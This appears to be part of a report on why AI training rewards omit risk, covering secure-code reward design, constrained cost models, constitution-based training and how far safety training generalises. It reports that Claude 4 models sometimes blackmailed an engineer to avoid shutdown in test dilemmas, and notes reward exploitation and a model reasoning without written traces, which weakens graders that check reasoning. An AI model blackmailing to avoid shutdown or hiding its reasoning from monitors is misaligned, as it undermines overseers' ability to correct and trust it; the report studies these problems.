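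Every developer's newest model wrote more secure code than its first, but none closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that were also secure. Google's working share rose from 69% to 94% over three generations, and its secure share rose by about as much, so the gap hardly changed. About two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs were both working and secure, far more than any agent managed on the harder tasks. A model can evidently become much safer while developers focus on making it more capable, perhaps because some defences are part of writing code well. Wu, Ge and colleagues make a similar point about memory errors, which agents avoided more often than any other kind of flaw. Agents almost never protected information that a program should withhold, because nobody had told them what was confidential.

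More capable models can also introduce flaws. In one task, older models wrote code that searched a text for an exact phrase. The newest leading models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the phrase as a pattern with special symbols. This is more flexible, but it lets an attacker submit a pattern that takes an enormous amount of computing time. Both versions would pass a test that only checks whether the search finds the right text.

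### When the tests punish caution

A reward based on tests may give security a negative weight. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) examined six tasks that an AI model passed without any security reminder but failed when given detailed security requirements. In four of them, the code was stricter than the task required. One application would not start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied. Another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a model trained on such tests would lose reward for being careful.

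A library's design can turn a security flaw into an ordinary failure that tests detect, without any change to the reward. For example, a program that receives a signed token proving a user's identity should accept only the signing method it expects. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working Go programs for such tasks failed to enforce this, compared with only 4% of the working Python programs. The Python library does not read a token unless the programmer names the method, so code that leaves it out doesn't work.

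### Putting security into the reward

The simplest remedy is a weighted sum. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses

reward = 0.6 × function + 0.4 × security,

where the first score comes from tests and the second from Bandit, a program that scans Python code for insecure patterns. With these weights, code that passes every test but gets the worst security score earns 0.6, while clean code that passes half the tests earns 0.7. In the pilot, however, the scanner found nothing wrong with any of the code, so every program received the full 0.4. The security term therefore made no difference to the ranking, like equal harm on the van's two routes. Either the code was safe or the scanner missed its flaws.

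*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du et al., 2026) explains that security scanners make poor rewards because they recognize a fixed list of flaws in certain languages, often need code that compiles, and are too slow to score thousands of programs at every training step. The researchers instead used existing collections of vulnerable code to train a reward model to find flaws. A program earns 2 points if this model finds no flaw of the kind the task tends to provoke, and 0 if it finds one.

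They also had to reward function, since an empty file has no flaws. Writing good tests for 24,000 training tasks would have cost too much, so they used a proxy, similarity to the code that the model wrote before the security training. One part of it concerns length:

| Change in number of lines | Points |
|---|---|
| From 30% shorter to 50% longer | 1 |
| Between 30% and 50% shorter | −0.5 |
| Anything beyond these limits | −2 |

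A program that loses more than half its lines receives a penalty as large as the most it could gain from being secure. The other part of the proxy compares the structure of the two programs.

This training raised the share of safe code by 11% to 16%. A combined measure of safety and function rose by about 10% compared with the original models, whereas earlier methods had lowered it by 14% to 54%. A security term can therefore make code safer without stopping it from working, but a badly designed one can make the code worse overall. *SoK* describes a method that scored best on security when only working programs were counted, often because it broke programs that had worked before.

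On four sets of test cases, the reward model detected about 81% of the flaws on average, and about 41% of the flaws it reported were not real. It also checks only for the kind of flaw expected in each task, so a program with a different flaw can still earn the full 2 points.

### Other ways to add safety

Developers can also keep harm apart from the main reward by training a separate cost model to predict how harmful raters would judge a reply. Training then solves

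maximize average reward, with average cost at or below a limit.

In practice the program maximizes reward − λ × cost. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ while the average is below it, much as Meituan's dispatch system raises the weight of a goal it is missing. The developer has to choose a limit instead of a weight. But the average can stay below the limit despite a rare disaster. If deleting a user's files has a cost of 100 and an agent does it once in 10,000 tasks, that adds only 0.01 to the average.

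A developer can also write rules, such as "a refusal must not insult the user", and have another model check each reply against them. Rules are easy to inspect and change, but they cover only the harms the developer thought of. To check for damage to files, a program could compare the computer's files before and after the task. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing an agent's impact on its environment. But a coding agent is supposed to change files, so the developer still has to specify which changes count as damage.

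Anthropic also trains its models on principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, and describes its own role in training as crucial. This approach might address harms that no rule or score covers, if the model applies the principles to new situations.

### How far safety training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic that used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

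The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Further reinforcement learning reduced it in their experiments, which would be surprising if the rewards had caused it. They concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while in the dilemmas the model used tools and acted by itself.

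They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in the dilemmas.

| Added training | Size (millions of tokens, or word pieces) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | About 1% |

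Training on the advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, still matched the best result on the dilemma test with about a twenty-eighth of the material. It also led to better results on a separate automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test result without a matching improvement in that assessment. A developer who looked only at the test results would have thought the two approaches equally good.

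Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on dilemmas similar to the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. An added term can therefore change behaviour mainly in the situations being tested, which also makes the test less informative.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that such documents also affect later training. Two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which statement of principles was described in the documents they were trained on beforehand.

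In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more evidence that the effects of training can carry over to new situations. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception, each with a public benchmark. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained on, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, so reducing a failure that has a good benchmark can take little compute.

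Lindsey is less optimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it in only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some training carries over, mostly in experiments on older models, and who warn that their methods may become less effective as models improve. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward, so principles in the training documents don't fix an omission in the reward used afterwards.

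Risk may also become harder to measure. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model does this, a grader that checks written reasoning for signs of bad intent has less text to check.

### Which causes have evidence behind them

The factors that might explain why routers and warehouses leave out risk have uneven support among AI developers.

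| Possible cause | Evidence for language models |
|---|---|
| Rare harm | Mostly against |
| Delayed harm | Analogy |
| No cheap automatic score | Direct, for code security |
| Harm to outsiders | Analogy |
| Safety research separate from launches | Direct, from one company |
| Launch decisions by short experiments | Direct, from one launch |
| Competition | Mostly analogy |
| No legal duty | Analogy |

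Rarity explains little about why these objectives omit risk. About 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working solutions contained a flaw that the tests could detect, so a few hundred programs are enough to measure an improvement, whereas measuring a drop in crashes takes millions of van trips. A successful attack on a given program may be rare, but a developer can count flaws without waiting for one. Flattery was common enough for people to notice it within days. Delay is a more plausible obstacle for harms such as emotional dependence, which a user's rating of a single reply can't capture. No experiment described above measured such a harm over months.

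Security is the best-supported case of a risk being left out because it is hard to score. Wu, Du and colleagues had to build their own reward model because scanners were too slow and narrow, while ordinary tests take little effort by comparison. The data teams that replaced a valid target with one they could predict faced a similar choice. Difficulty of scoring is a weaker excuse for the GPT-4o update. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and outside researchers had published work on it. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, and began adding one within days of the rollback.

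OpenAI's account also gives direct evidence of a gap between the company's research and its launches. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model echoes the user, but this research was not yet part of the launch process. The account doesn't show that separate teams caused the gap, since one team can also fail to use its own findings. At Anthropic, the safety training had fallen behind the way people used the models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other kinds of training are changing quickly. They don't say whether the division of work between teams caused this lag.

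The evidence on short experiments is clearer, because OpenAI says it decided to launch based on good results from users. But this evidence covers only one decision, and a company explaining a public failure has reasons to describe it as an honest mistake. Lambert similarly explains that researchers and engineers tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and rejects the theory that OpenAI intended the flattery.

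Lambert writes that the industry faces growing pressure to retain users, but that people who train model behaviour at leading laboratories don't have retention in mind. This account is second-hand, and executives could feel the pressure even if trainers don't. Rankings could also create competitive pressure. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that the leaderboards people use to choose a coding model rank mainly by functional tests and rarely consider security. A developer whose model lost 1.5 points on working code to gain 21.5 points on security would drop in such a ranking, just as a health-care developer would have dropped in a comparison of cost predictions. Nobody has shown that a developer left security out of a reward for this reason.

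Harm to outsiders can't explain the flattery, which affected OpenAI's own users. That explanation fits insecure code better, because the people whose data leaks are often customers of the company that runs the program, not of the company that trained the model. But the studies of code security did not examine who bears the losses from an attack or whether that influenced the choice of reward. The legal-duty explanation rests on the comparison with airlines and hazardous cargo. Testing it on AI developers would mean comparing rewards before and after a law required them to count a harm, or between developers that were and weren't subject to the law.

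Santos de Moura and colleagues compared developers by the security of their models' code, not by their training objectives. OpenAI's gap was 17.5 percentage points narrower for its newest model than for its first, while Google's difference of 2.7 points was not statistically significant. A security term in OpenAI's reward could explain this, but so could its training data or the way its newer models reason before answering. Wu, Du and colleagues separated the effect of the reward from most of these other factors by comparing the same models before and after adding a security term. Their experiment shows what such a term can do, but it doesn't explain why a developer would leave it out.
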